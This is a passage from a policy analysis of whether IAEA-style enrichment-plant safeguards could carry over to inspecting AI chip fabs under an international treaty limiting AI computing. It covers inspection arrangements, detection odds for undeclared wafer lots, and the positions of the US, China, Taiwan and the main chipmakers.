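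The owner of an enrichment plant could also decide fairly freely how much to reveal about the uranium, because fuel buyers had little to lose if an inspector measured a cylinder. A foundry cannot make that choice alone, because its customers own the designs and often compete with one another. Most of these customers may have nothing to do with AI, yet inspectors would have to look at some of their lots to confirm that they contained no AI chips. Some lots may be for military equipment, and a government might refuse to let foreign inspectors see them at all.

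Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could review chip designs under strong information security, and that inspectors could test a few randomly chosen chips against the designs. This would limit how many people saw the designs, but the experts would learn much more than IAEA inspectors, who never see the inside of a centrifuge. An expert who reviewed a processor's full layout would have the equivalent of the centrifuge drawings, and for several companies at once.

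### Where a fab is easier to inspect

Inspectors would have more time to detect undeclared production at a fab than at an enrichment plant. In the Brookhaven example, the undeclared cylinders had to stay connected for 19 days. An undeclared lot would be in the fab for around three months, more than four times as long, and the operator could do little to speed up its hundreds of steps.

Inspectors would have plenty of time to find an undeclared lot, but they would be unlikely to come across it by chance. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month has about 300,000 in process at any time, or 12,000 lots in boxes that look alike.

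Inspectors would also have time to detect a diversion after the wafers left the fab. A state might turn HEU into bomb parts within weeks, but AI wafers still have to be cut, packaged, tested and assembled into servers, and training then takes weeks or months more. Packaging and memory are also bottlenecks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier AI chips and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An operator with a few hundred undeclared processors would need memory from one of those companies, which might also have to account for the memory it makes.

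Nobody has worked out how long the whole sequence of secret chip production would take a determined government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this breakout time as an open research question, along with how it depends on what a country starts with. A treaty body could use the answer to decide how soon it needed to detect an undeclared run, much as inspectors use the conversion time for uranium.

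There are also few places to inspect. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that probably only two or three plants support the generation of technology that most AI chips use. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs for cutting-edge AI chips worldwide. That is comparable with the number of centrifuge plants the IAEA already inspects. The total depends on how old a technology the treaty covers, and would rise if lower limits made less advanced chips worth controlling.

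Secret plants like Natanz and Fordow are also a smaller worry for chips than for uranium. A leading-edge fab is hard to hide, and it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. China's domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips, so inspectors could not look only at TSMC and its suppliers. But they would know where the main plants were, and could concentrate on what happened inside them.

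## Which of the arrangements could carry over to a chip fab?

The arrangements that get inspectors into an enrichment plant and stop its operator from rewriting the records would mostly work in a chip fab, some better than they do for uranium, but most of the measurements inspectors use to determine what they are looking at would fail. The verdicts in the table are judgements based on how the two kinds of plant work, not on trials.

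| Arrangement | Verdict | What inspectors would see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced entry within two hours | Carries over with changes | Machines, rails and boxes as they are that day | Recipes, masks, the contents of the boxes |
| Agreed routes and shrouding | Carries over with changes | The outsides of machines, and agreed parts of the lot records | Screens, machine settings, test results |
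| Design verification with a list of essential equipment | Carries over | The number and position of lithography machines, doors and rail links | How the fab uses the machines |
| Mailbox declarations with random checks | Carries over | The records of the lots they pick | The records of all other lots |
| Holding times | Carries over for samples and scrap, fails for finished wafers | Retained chips and rejected wafers | Nothing extra |
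| Material balance | Carries over for wafers, fails for working chips | Wafers started, finished and scrapped | Yield |
| Sealed or shared instruments | Carries over with changes | Counts of wafers and the masks used on them | Patterns and settings |
| Swipe sampling | Fails | Nothing useful | Everything |
| Yes/no measurement | Fails in its present form | Pass or fail | The chip's layout |

### Two hours' notice in a cleanroom

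A fab runs day and night all year, so somebody is always there to receive inspectors. Barring inspectors at weekends would also do less harm than at an enrichment plant, because an undeclared lot has to stay in the fab for about three months and would still be there on weekdays.

Cleanroom procedures would be only a minor obstacle to inspectors. Visitors wear suits, hoods and gloves because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, and they leave ordinary paper and most instruments outside. An inspectorate could train its staff in these procedures and keep clean cameras and code readers under seal at the fab, as the IAEA keeps check weights at enrichment plants. Inspectors could easily dress and be briefed within two hours.

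Two hours would give a fab's operator time to hide evidence. Removing altered pipework from a cascade hall takes longer than that, but an undeclared lot fits in a box that one person can lift, so staff could carry it out of the cleanroom and put it back the next day. A few steps must follow one another within hours, before an exposed surface deteriorates, but for most of the process the wafers can sit in a closed box.

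The rule therefore needs an addition. When the inspectorate announced a visit, it could switch on its own cameras at the cleanroom doors, much as Boyer and colleagues proposed for the stations where uranium cylinders connect. Stopping the overhead rail would be too disruptive, but the operator could record every box it moved until the inspectors arrived. A cleanroom has few doors because each one lets in dust, and cameras there would show people and boxes without revealing recipes. The Hexapartite negotiators decided they did not need a monitored boundary around the cascade hall. A boundary would be more useful at a fab, where the operator could carry out what it wanted to hide.

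### A lot that stays for 90 days

The Brookhaven formula for random inspections shows how many visits a fab might need. The following is a worked illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that an operator runs one undeclared lot during the year, that it spends 90 days in the fab, and that inspectors come on r days chosen independently at random. If they always recognise the lot when they are there, the chance of catching it is

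P = 1 − (1 − 90/365)^r.

It takes three visits a year to get at least an even chance (57%) and nine to get at least a 90% chance (92%), though eight fall just short. By comparison, a 1,000-tonne enrichment plant needed 13 visits for an even chance of finding undeclared cylinders.

The 90 days is an assumption, but it is consistent with recent events at TSMC, the largest foundry. TSMC reports that it started volume production of its 2-nanometre chips in 2025. Tom's Hardware noted after the company's results for the first quarter of 2026 that it had not yet formally shipped any to customers. That suggests at least three months between starting the wafers and delivering them, though a new process may be slower than an established one. If a lot took 60 days, an even chance would require four visits and a 90% chance would require thirteen. If it took 120 days, they would require two and six.

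Recognising the lot is harder than timing the visits, and the result depends far more on it. If inspectors recognise the lot only one time in ten, the chance of success on each visit drops from about 25% to 2.5%. They would then need 28 visits a year for an even chance of success, and 93 for a 90% chance.

Inspectors would achieve roughly one in ten by checking a tenth of the boxes. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a commentary, puts the likely maximum output of Intel's newest production line at about 40,000 wafers a month. With three months' production in process, such a line would hold 120,000 wafers, or 4,800 lots. Checking a tenth of them would mean reading the codes on 480 boxes.

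Undeclared lots are easier to detect when the operator has to hide more of them. The cases below assume 1, 4 or 390 undeclared lots, all in the fab during the same 90 days. One lot is more than enough for a prohibited training run under the strictest proposed limit, and 4 and 390 lots correspond to the looser limits.

| Undeclared lots | Share of boxes checked on each visit | Visits a year for a 50% chance |
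|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 3 |
| 1 | 10% | 28 |
| 4 | 10% | 8 |
| 390 | 1% | 3 |

Finding a single lot takes about 14,000 box checks a year, whether inspectors make three long visits or 28 shorter ones. That is fewer than 40 checks a day, so one or two inspectors stationed at the fab could do them. A code reader on the overhead rail could do the checks without inspectors.

All these figures assume that inspectors who check an undeclared box will recognise it as undeclared. If the operator has given the box a convincing record, the formula no longer applies, because inspectors who are fooled by the record on the first visit will be fooled by it on later visits too. The value of the other arrangements therefore depends largely on how much they help inspectors recognise what they find.

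### Routes through the building and through the data

A route through a fab would be easy to agree on, since staff could cover the screens and the route could bypass the mask store. But inspectors would learn little from the walk, because a fab has nothing like the altered pipes they look for in a cascade hall. Its machines look the same whatever the wafers inside them are for.

The two sides would also need to agree on which data inspectors could see, because the evidence is in the factory software. Inspectors might see each lot's number, the codes on its wafers, and the time and place of each lithography step. They would not see temperatures, gas flows or test results. Leaving out the steps between lithography steps would protect the order of operations, from which a competitor could learn a good deal. Inspectors would lose little information, because a lot returns to lithography for every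 layer. A lot with 50 lithography steps in 90 days would appear in the record about every two days.

An operator can hide a violation by blanking out data, as it can by shrouding equipment. Machine settings are safe to withhold, since inspectors don't need them to follow a lot through the fab. Withholding data on engineering and test lots isn't safe, because the operator could then label an undeclared run as an experiment. The IAEA treats shrouding as a last resort in cascade halls, and the same principle would suit a fab's database.

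A foundry could replace customers' names with codes, but the order volumes would still identify the largest customers. Tom's Hardware infers from TSMC's annual report that Nvidia provided 19% of the company's revenue in 2025 and Apple 17%. Anyone who saw a year of coded orders could probably match the two biggest codes to those names, then follow each company's orders month by month. Letting inspectors open the records of individual lots would be safer than giving them totals by customer.

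### Counting the lithography machines

Design verification carries over best. The IAEA keeps a list of essential equipment for each type of nuclear plant. The agency regards a plant as capable of operating from the day such equipment arrives until inspectors have confirmed that it has been removed or disabled, whatever the owner says about its plans. Inspectors can also check that the equipment works and estimate how much it could produce.

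Lithography machines would come first on the list for a fab. Every layer of every chip needs one, and they are large, expensive and few enough to count. ASML could tell the inspectorate how many extreme ultraviolet machines it had delivered and where, as a check on the fab's own declaration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a register of such equipment and random visits to confirm that each machine is still at the site and on the production line listed there. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking the equipment would become more useful as the limits on computing fell and smaller fabs began to matter.

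A list confined to extreme ultraviolet machines would leave out the machines that make some AI chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes processors for Huawei with an older kind of lithography. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has produced tens of thousands of wafers of the main part of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. To cover such chips, the list would have to include the older machines, which are more numerous and also make ordinary chips.

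SMIC's fabs also show why inspectors need to verify the building as well as its contents. An overhead track carries wafers between two of the fabs, which SemiAnalysis describes as one continuous cleanroom. If inspectors treated the two as separate plants, the operator could send a batch of wafers to the other fab whenever they visited one. Inspectors would have to visit both together or monitor the track, as they would a header pipe that runs through a wall.

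Keeping the list current would take more work than at an enrichment plant, where centrifuges stay in place for years. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC is converting machines in Taiwan from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one and shifting capacity among three generations of technology. An annual check would soon be out of date, so the operator would have to report each change, and inspectors would verify a selection of them.

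Existing fabs would be harder to equip than new ones. The IAEA warns that adding its equipment to a finished enrichment plant can be difficult. Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA's guidance for designers as a way to make plants easier and cheaper to inspect, but a treaty signed in the next few years would apply mainly to fabs that already exist. For example, TSMC's newest 3-nanometre fab in Tainan is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027.

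Inspectors can learn from the equipment list what a fab could make, and the list would expose a hidden production line but not a hidden lot of wafers. If each wafer needs 50 passes through lithography, a lot of 25 wafers needs 1,250 passes. At 150 wafers an hour, those passes take about eight hours of one machine's time, spread over three months.

### A mailbox for wafer lots

Staff at an enrichment plant have to enter each cylinder in the mailbox, but a fab's software already records each lot at every step. The fab's operator would only need to commit to that record before knowing when inspectors were coming.

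A foundry could commit to its records without handing them over by sending the inspectorate a hash for each lot every day. A hash is a short code computed from a file. If the file is suitably prepared, the hash reveals nothing useful about it, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash. The foundry would keep the records on its own computers. On a random visit, it would open only the records of the lots the inspectors chose, and they would check that the hashes matched. This would disclose less than the mailbox system at enrichment plants, where the operator gives the agency the whole declaration.

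The chip industry is interested in similar tools to help buyers detect counterfeits and substitutions. SEMI, its trade association, describes digital signatures and hashes that link a chip's design files and manufacturing records to the finished silicon. A treaty could build on such a system, but it would face a different threat, because an operator with an undeclared lot, unlike a chipmaker fighting counterfeiters, would not want its records to be accurate.

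Inspectors would have to check the records against the fab floor and the floor against the records. They can find out whether a declared lot is missing by choosing it from the records and asking to see it. To find an undeclared lot, they have to choose a box on the floor and ask for its entry. A machine can open the box in clean air and read the codes that lasers mark on individual wafers, so nobody has to touch them.

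An operator could still mark an undeclared lot with the codes of a declared one, and a spot check of either box would find nothing wrong. If inspectors checked a tenth of all boxes, they would have only about a 1% chance of picking both boxes. Code readers covering the whole rail could reveal the duplicate by recording the same lot in two places at once, but only if the operator could not bypass them.

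The hash proves that nobody has changed the record, but the record could have been false from the start. Scher makes a similar point about records in AI research. He thinks they would be easier to demand than resident auditors but would provide weaker evidence, and he suggests comparing them with the organisation's visible output.

A fab's records could be accurate and still not reveal a violation. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei, which American export controls were meant to cut off, obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC through Bitmain, Sophgo and other design firms because TSMC's checks on its customers were weak. Those lots would have appeared in a mailbox like any others, and every box of wafers would have matched its entry. To detect the violation, somebody would have had to check who ordered the chips and what the chips were.

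### What is worth holding back

Wafers in process don't need to be held for inspection the way uranium cylinders are, because each lot already spends about three months in the fab. If inspectors came once a month, each lot would be there for about three visits.

Holding finished wafers for inspection would be very expensive. At a fab making 40,000 wafers a month, a 14-day hold would leave nearly 19,000 wafers idle, or about 750 lots, compared with about four product cylinders at a 1,000-tonne enrichment plant. Customers waiting for AI processors would not accept the delay, and the hold would bring little benefit unless inspectors had a test to run on the wafers.

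The fab could instead keep a few chips from each lot under the inspectorate's seal and ship the rest. Enrichment plants already store uranium samples this way. If a retained chip later turned out to be forbidden, the rest of the lot would already have shipped, but the tracking system should show where those chips went. Inspectors would have to choose the retained chips themselves, because otherwise the operator could supply harmless ones.

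Rejected wafers and chips are better suited to being held, because holding them only takes up storage space. The operator would keep them until inspectors could watch them being destroyed. Aarne and Petrie likewise suggest sending failed chips to a trusted facility to be destroyed.

Watching the scrap would also make the material balance much more useful. Borecraft puts TSMC's 2-nanometre production at roughly 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and mentions estimates as high as 140,000. On the lower figure, the 0.2% error that the IAEA expects in an enrichment plant's material balance would be 180 wafers a month, or about seven lots. Counting wafers avoids that error, but if the fab wrote off even 1% of its wafers without a witness, it could divert 36 lots a month and record them as scrap.

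The wafer balance doesn't require the fab to disclose its yield, but a balance of working chips fails inside the fab because it would require that disclosure. Inspectors could instead follow whole wafers to the packaging plant and count the chips there, including rejects.

### Instruments on the lithography machines

The best place in a fab for an instrument like the shared scales at Georges Besse II is the lithography machine, because every lot must pass through it. The instrument would record the wafer codes and the mask number, but not the pattern or the settings.

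A count of exposures alone would not be enough to detect an undeclared lot, because its exposures could be passed off as repeats. When an exposure goes wrong, staff strip off the light-sensitive layer and repeat it. A line with 40,000 wafers a month and 50 lithography steps per wafer makes two million exposures a month. If staff repeated 1% of them, there would be 20,000 repeats a month, while an undeclared lot adds only about 420 exposures. If the instrument also recorded wafer codes, inspectors could check that each repeat belonged to a declared wafer.

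Aarne and Petrie go further and propose locking manufacturing equipment to a single approved design. A representative of an international body would have to authorise each machine before it could make anything else. The proposal is for factories that make a small security processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and verify what the chip was doing. These factories would also have cameras and perhaps one resident representative from each major bloc. Such a lock suits a plant with one product whose design all parties have agreed on. At a foundry with hundreds of products, inspectors would constantly have to approve changes, so a more practical lock would accept any mask on a registered list.

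These data are harder to trust because the operator controls the machines. The inspectorate could be present when the toolmaker installs the instrument, seal it, and send the data out through a one-way link, as at Georges Besse II. The instrument need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should meet this standard, which is the one used in IAEA verification.

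Such instruments would be good at finding extra copies of a declared chip, because the extra wafers would have no valid entry. They would not detect a false label on a mask, so a forbidden design with an approved mask number would pass every count.

### Fingerprints in place of swipes

Swipe sampling would not work in a chip fab because an undeclared lot leaves no distinctive residue, and the cleanroom's filters and constant cleaning would remove much of the residue anyway. Inspectors would need another way to detect a violation after it has ended.

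Inspectors might be able to use the chips themselves to detect undeclared production. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) describes device fingerprinting, which uses tiny manufacturing variations to give each chip an identity that nobody can copy. If fabs had to register the fingerprint of every AI chip, an unregistered chip found in a data centre years later would be evidence of an undeclared run. An operator who removed the evidence from the fab would still have to hide the chips from inspectors for as long as anyone used them.

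Inspectors can detect a violation from a swipe taken at the plant where it happened, but a chip's fingerprint helps only after someone has found the chip. The fingerprint also identifies an individual chip without showing what the chip can do, so it would not expose a forbidden design registered under a permitted name.

### What a yes/no test on chips would have to do

A chip version of the go/no-go enrichment test would have to check one thing about a wafer without revealing its layout, such as whether the chip matches an approved design or whether it exceeds a performance limit. Checking for a match is simpler because the instrument only has to compare two patterns, while judging performance would require analyzing what the circuits do.

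Both the foundry and the inspectors would have to trust the instrument. The foundry would want to be sure that it kept no image of the chip, and the inspectors would want to be sure that nobody had rigged it to give a positive result every time. They could build several identical instruments, let each side pick one at random to take apart, and use another for the inspection.

The test would also have to work before packaging and leave the wafer usable, or at least sacrifice very few chips. It could not work on every lot in the fab, because wafers near the start of the process carry almost no pattern.

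False alarms would do more damage at a chip fab than at an enrichment plant. A line that finishes 40,000 wafers a month completes 1,600 lots of 25 wafers, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean 16 disputes a month. An enrichment operator can settle a dispute with a sample of gas, but a foundry might have to show inspectors the customer's layout, which the test was meant to keep secret.

A crude test might measure only the size of the chips on a finished wafer. An alarm set at four square centimetres would catch the largest AI processors, which measure about eight, but not phone processors, which measure about one. The test would reveal only what a buyer could learn by opening the product. But it would also stop some large server and networking chips, and an operator could defeat it by making an AI processor as several smaller chips and joining them later. An enrichment plant operator can't defeat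 the uranium test this way, because combining batches of 5% uranium doesn't raise the enrichment.

Perhaps the closest published proposal to a matching test is Aarne and Petrie's plan for their security processors. Inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand, test them extensively, and image at least some of them in great detail to check that they match the expected design. If p is the share sampled and n the number of altered devices, the chance of sampling at least one is

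1 − (1 − p)^n.

A random sample of one device in a thousand has a 63% chance of including at least one altered device if a thousand have been altered. The chance falls to 32% if 390 chips have been altered, which is the number that could reach the strictest training limit in a month.

Inspectors could make sure their sample included a chip from every mislabelled lot, without taking more chips, by picking exactly one from each lot instead of drawing at random from the whole output. A lot yields about a thousand AI processors if each wafer has forty working ones, so a sample of one in a thousand already averages one chip per lot. This method would still miss undeclared lots, since nobody would offer those for sampling.

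Aarne and Petrie propose a procedure but do not report a working instrument. Their case is also easier than that of a commercial chip, because all parties would know the security processor's design, so images of it would expose no secret. For a commercial chip, someone would have to hold a reference image as sensitive as the masks. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues evaluated existing ways to protect chip production from tampering in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) and found that no single technique was sufficient. They recommend several layers of checks, with neutral verifiers and ways to share data without exposing secrets.

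The test might be easier to build for masks than for wafers. The pattern on a mask is usually four times as large as on the chip, and one set of masks serves thousands of wafers. Inspectors could test each set once, seal its identity, and rely on the lithography instruments to record where the fab used it. They would then have perhaps a few hundred designs to test instead of thousands of lots. But a leak from the test would expose the customer's complete layout.

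## Could chipmakers and their governments strike a similar bargain?

Installing cameras at a fab's doors or instruments on its lithography machines would require the consent of the company and its government. The six governments of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP) gave that consent for centrifuge plants more easily because they were on friendly terms and most already had a treaty duty to accept inspectors. No treaty obliges anyone to open a fab to inspectors, and the two most powerful governments involved, those of the United States and China, are rivals.

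### Who would have to agree

The number of parties would not be an obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at or near the leading edge, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC is their closest Chinese counterpart. Japan would probably join these companies' five home governments, because Japanese companies supply other essential machines and Japan backs Rapidus, a new company that wants to make 2-nanometre chips. That would make six governments, the same number as in the HSP.

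Their interests differ more than those of the HSP governments did. The entries below are inferences from each party's position, not stated policies.

| Technology holder and government | Possible gain | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | A recognised role in an agreement between larger powers | Losing its technical lead |
| Samsung, South Korea | The same rules as its larger competitor | Revealing its yields to customers and rivals |
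| Intel, United States | Knowledge of how many AI chips China makes | Foreign inspectors near military chips |
| SMIC, China | Relief from export controls, and limits on American computing power | Revealing its output and its suppliers |
| ASML, Netherlands | Clear rules on where it may sell | Fewer sales if a treaty caps chip production |
| Equipment makers and Rapidus, Japan | Continued access to customers and tools | Leaks of machine designs and new processes |

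China has practical reasons to fear that inspections would expose its suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the US Commerce Department fined the American toolmaker Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Inspectors at a Chinese fab would need a list of its essential machines, and American officials could use the same list to find other illegal shipments. China might therefore insist that the inspectorate keep serial numbers confidential, or that the United States promise not to punish past deliveries.

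Chip designers such as Nvidia would probably lobby hard to protect the designs they entrust to foundries. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, semiconductor companies seem to dislike the Chip Security Act, an American proposal to verify where chips are. Checking a finished chip's location is much less intrusive than checking its design in a foundry.

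### A duty to create from scratch

The Dutch and the West Germans had accepted inspection by joining the NPT. They could argue about what inspectors might see at Almelo, but refusing inspection altogether would have meant breaking or leaving the treaty. Chip negotiators would have to settle whether to have inspections as well as how to conduct them, and a company that disliked the procedures could oppose the whole agreement.

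Belfield suggests using access to chips as the incentive to join. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. That could persuade countries that buy chips, but it would have less effect on Taiwan or South Korea, which make them.

Access to equipment is the stronger incentive for chipmakers. The control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would normally refuse transfers of chipmaking machines to anyone outside it, and would halt production at any fab the authorities could not track. TSMC, Samsung and Intel need a steady supply of machines, spare parts and service, so they could hardly stay out if the Dutch, Japanese and American governments all backed the rule. Export controls already deny SMIC extreme ultraviolet machines, so the supplier governments could threaten it with few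 further equipment restrictions and would have to offer it something instead.

Foundries already have a limited duty to disclose. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that requires them to vet the companies whose chips they make. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule covers processors and other logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre technology or better. To export such a chip without a licence, a foundry needs an approved party to attest to the chip's performance. The foundry must also collect information on its design customers and report to the Commerce Department.

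The rule shows that a government with enough leverage can make foundries disclose some of their customers' confidential information. But it is a poor model for a treaty, because the information goes to one government, which uses it to keep chips from another. Chinese design companies cannot obtain approved status.

Without a treaty, an inspectorate could ask companies for records but could not demand them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the nuclear agency's tools. It rates voluntary reporting by AI developers as moderately feasible, but gives full inventories of data-centre hardware a low rating because no central body can require them. For the same reason, no one could require a fab to file daily records of its wafer lots without a treaty.

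### Rivals at the same table

The HSP governments wanted to keep centrifuge designs from outsiders. In a chip agreement, each party would also want to keep its secrets from the other parties.

The United States goes further and tries to limit how many advanced chips China has. According to CSIS, US export controls are meant to degrade China's AI capabilities in the short term to give the United States time to extend its lead. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total AI computing power. An agreement that traced every new chip would close off much of this supply, and China would want something in return. The obvious offer would be legal access to chips or machines, which American policy is meant to deny it.

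The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026). Rivalry alone therefore does not rule out inspections at fabs.

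But each side had agreed to give up a whole class of missiles, and the inspectors at the gates did not need to learn how the factories worked. A limit on AI chips would restrict a large, profitable industry, and inspectors would have to work inside it. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) adds that the IAEA's founders could build on broad agreement after the Second World War about the danger of nuclear weapons. Experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable threat.

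The view that rivalry is too strong therefore describes the present better. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and that verification might leak sensitive information. Their case depends on both governments deciding that an unrestricted race is more dangerous than these losses. If that happened, distrust would become a reason to want inspectors, since neither government would accept the other's word.

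Even if agreement is impossible now, delay can make a later agreement harder to verify. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classifies a state's refusal of international verification as reversible, but the loss of the ability to track new chip production as difficult to reverse. A government can change its mind about inspectors within months, but it cannot easily bring chipmaking back into a few fabs once many countries have learned how to do it.

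### Secrets among friends

Secrecy would still be a problem if China were left out. The Urenco governments quarrelled over inspections even though they shared a company, and chip companies in friendly countries compete directly with each other.

Taiwan treats TSMC's technology as a matter of national security. In December 2025 The New York Times' *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets* reported that the government was using for the first time a 2022 law that protects chipmakers' trade secrets on national security grounds. On 2 December prosecutors charged the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies machines to TSMC. Reuters' *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit in TSMC trade secrets case* (2025) reported that the unit was the first company indicted under the National Security Act over the alleged theft of core technology secrets,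 and that it faced a fine of up to $3.8 million.

The case followed the indictment of a former employee in August. Prosecutors accused Tokyo Electron of doing too little to prevent the theft of TSMC's data. Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they did not accuse the company of using the data. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that Tokyo Electron also has ties to Rapidus. TrendForce reports that twelve of the leaked pages contained core technology secrets, which led prosecutors to bring national security charges against the individuals.

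TSMC has also sued a former executive whom it accuses of sharing secrets with Intel. Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, mentions experts' concern that Taiwan is pursuing close partners under laws it designed to counter China.

These cases suggest that Taiwan would demand more of an inspectorate than a general promise of confidentiality, since twelve pages can be enough to justify national security charges. TSMC would want inspectors to see as few documents as possible and take none away. It might also want someone to be liable for leaks, just as Taiwanese prosecutors hold an employer responsible for failing to supervise its staff. International organisations seldom accept such liability, and the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly rules it out for leaks by its inspectors.

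Criminal law would also be hard to apply, because international inspectors normally have immunity for their official acts. This prevents a host from arresting them for finding something unwelcome. A chip agreement could require the head of the inspectorate to waive immunity when there is good evidence that an inspector passed on secrets. An independent panel would have to review that evidence, or a host could use false accusations to remove inspectors it disliked.

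### Inspecting a place that cannot sign

Taiwan has most of the fabs that matter for AI chips. China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state, which could keep it out of an ordinary treaty. But IAEA inspectors have worked there for decades, even though Taiwan has not belonged to the agency since 1971.

The legal basis is a three-way agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). In 1955 the United States and Taiwan, as the Republic of China, agreed to cooperate on civil nuclear energy. The United States would supply equipment and materials and have the right to check that Taiwan used them peacefully. The three-way agreement, which replaced a similar one from 1964, gave that task to the IAEA and suspended the American right for any item on the agency's list. If the agency finds that it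 can no longer safeguard an item, the item comes off the list and the United States can exercise its right again. Taiwan's government still held China's seat at the United Nations when the IAEA's Board approved the agreement in February 1971, but it lost the seat later that year, before the parties signed.

A separate agreement from 1969 covers a research reactor. The arrangements have expanded since Taiwan left the agency. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, in *IAEA* (2025), says that in 1998 it accepted the additional protocol's measures through an exchange of letters with the agency. The commission also helps carry out routine and unannounced inspections.

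This precedent may be more useful for chips than anything in the HSP, because the inspectors' rights came from a supplier's conditions. The Netherlands could require anyone who buys or services an extreme ultraviolet machine to accept inspection, then hand the inspections to an international body. Contracts would bind TSMC and an exchange of letters would bind Taiwan's regulator, and neither would require China to recognise Taiwan as a state. As in the precedent, if the inspectorate could no longer work at a fab, the supplier government would regain the right to send its own inspectors or stop servicing the machines.

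China might still object. The IAEA took over inspections in Taiwan under the 1964 agreement, years before the change at the United Nations, and China may find it easier to tolerate an old practice than to approve a new one. Taiwan would also be accepting rules written by others. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China the first seats on its governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In the HSP, by contrast, the Netherlands hosted the disputed plant and took part in the negotiations.

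Taiwan could offer both powers TSMC's production records. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that these records could show which AI chips exist without either power having to trust the other's count. A chip typically carries a permanent code that identifies its wafer lot, its wafer and its position on the wafer. China may doubt the neutrality of a company that follows American export rules, and the records would not cover SMIC's chips. Both sides would still find the records more credible than a list drawn up in Washington or Beijing.

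### Which inspectorate?

Governments could assign inspections to a body like the IAEA, to one like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), or to inspectors from the technology holders. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared such choices in a database of 99 verified compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. In treaties between two parties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties use an organisation's inspectors 47% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Organisations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much, and this method suits instruments on lithography machines.

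They propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. It would rely first on continuous monitoring, including data on semiconductor exports, and send inspectors to follow up anomalies and make routine visits to the most important sites. Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. If the new organisation copied the OPCW's membership and worked only in member states, it would have no access to the largest foundry's main plants, which are in Taiwan. It would need the power to make agreements with non-members, as the IAEA can.

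It would also need the right to choose its own inspection days. The OPCW can carry out a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator at 12 hours' notice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have not asked for these inspections when the suspect had a powerful patron, and propose letting unusual data trigger an inspection automatically. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead require the governing council to approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States could block one at Intel and China could block one at SMIC. The IAEA needs no such vote to visit cascade halls and can send inspectors whenever it likes within the agreed limits.

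An inspectorate could give the United States or China reliable evidence of a violation by the other, but it could not force the violator to stop. Wasil describes how the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation, while Russia's support protected Syria from stronger measures in the UN Security Council.

Each power might trust that evidence more if its own nationals had helped to collect it. But a foundry would be especially reluctant to let engineers from a competing country into its cleanroom. American and Chinese inspectors could instead count sealed boxes at the gates of each other's fabs, as at Votkinsk, while an international staff checked records and instruments inside. There is precedent for having two inspectorates at one site, since Euratom and the Brazilian-Argentine agency ABACC already inspect enrichment plants alongside the IAEA.

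### Hiring people who know what they are looking at

The IAEA lets a state object to individual inspectors, and fab owners would want the same right. If Taiwan refused all Chinese inspectors and China refused all Americans, the inspectorate would need enough inspectors from other countries. But many of the engineers who understand leading-edge production come from the countries that would be inspected. Inspectors from countries not under inspection might be less loyal to a competitor, but the inspectorate would have to train more of them.

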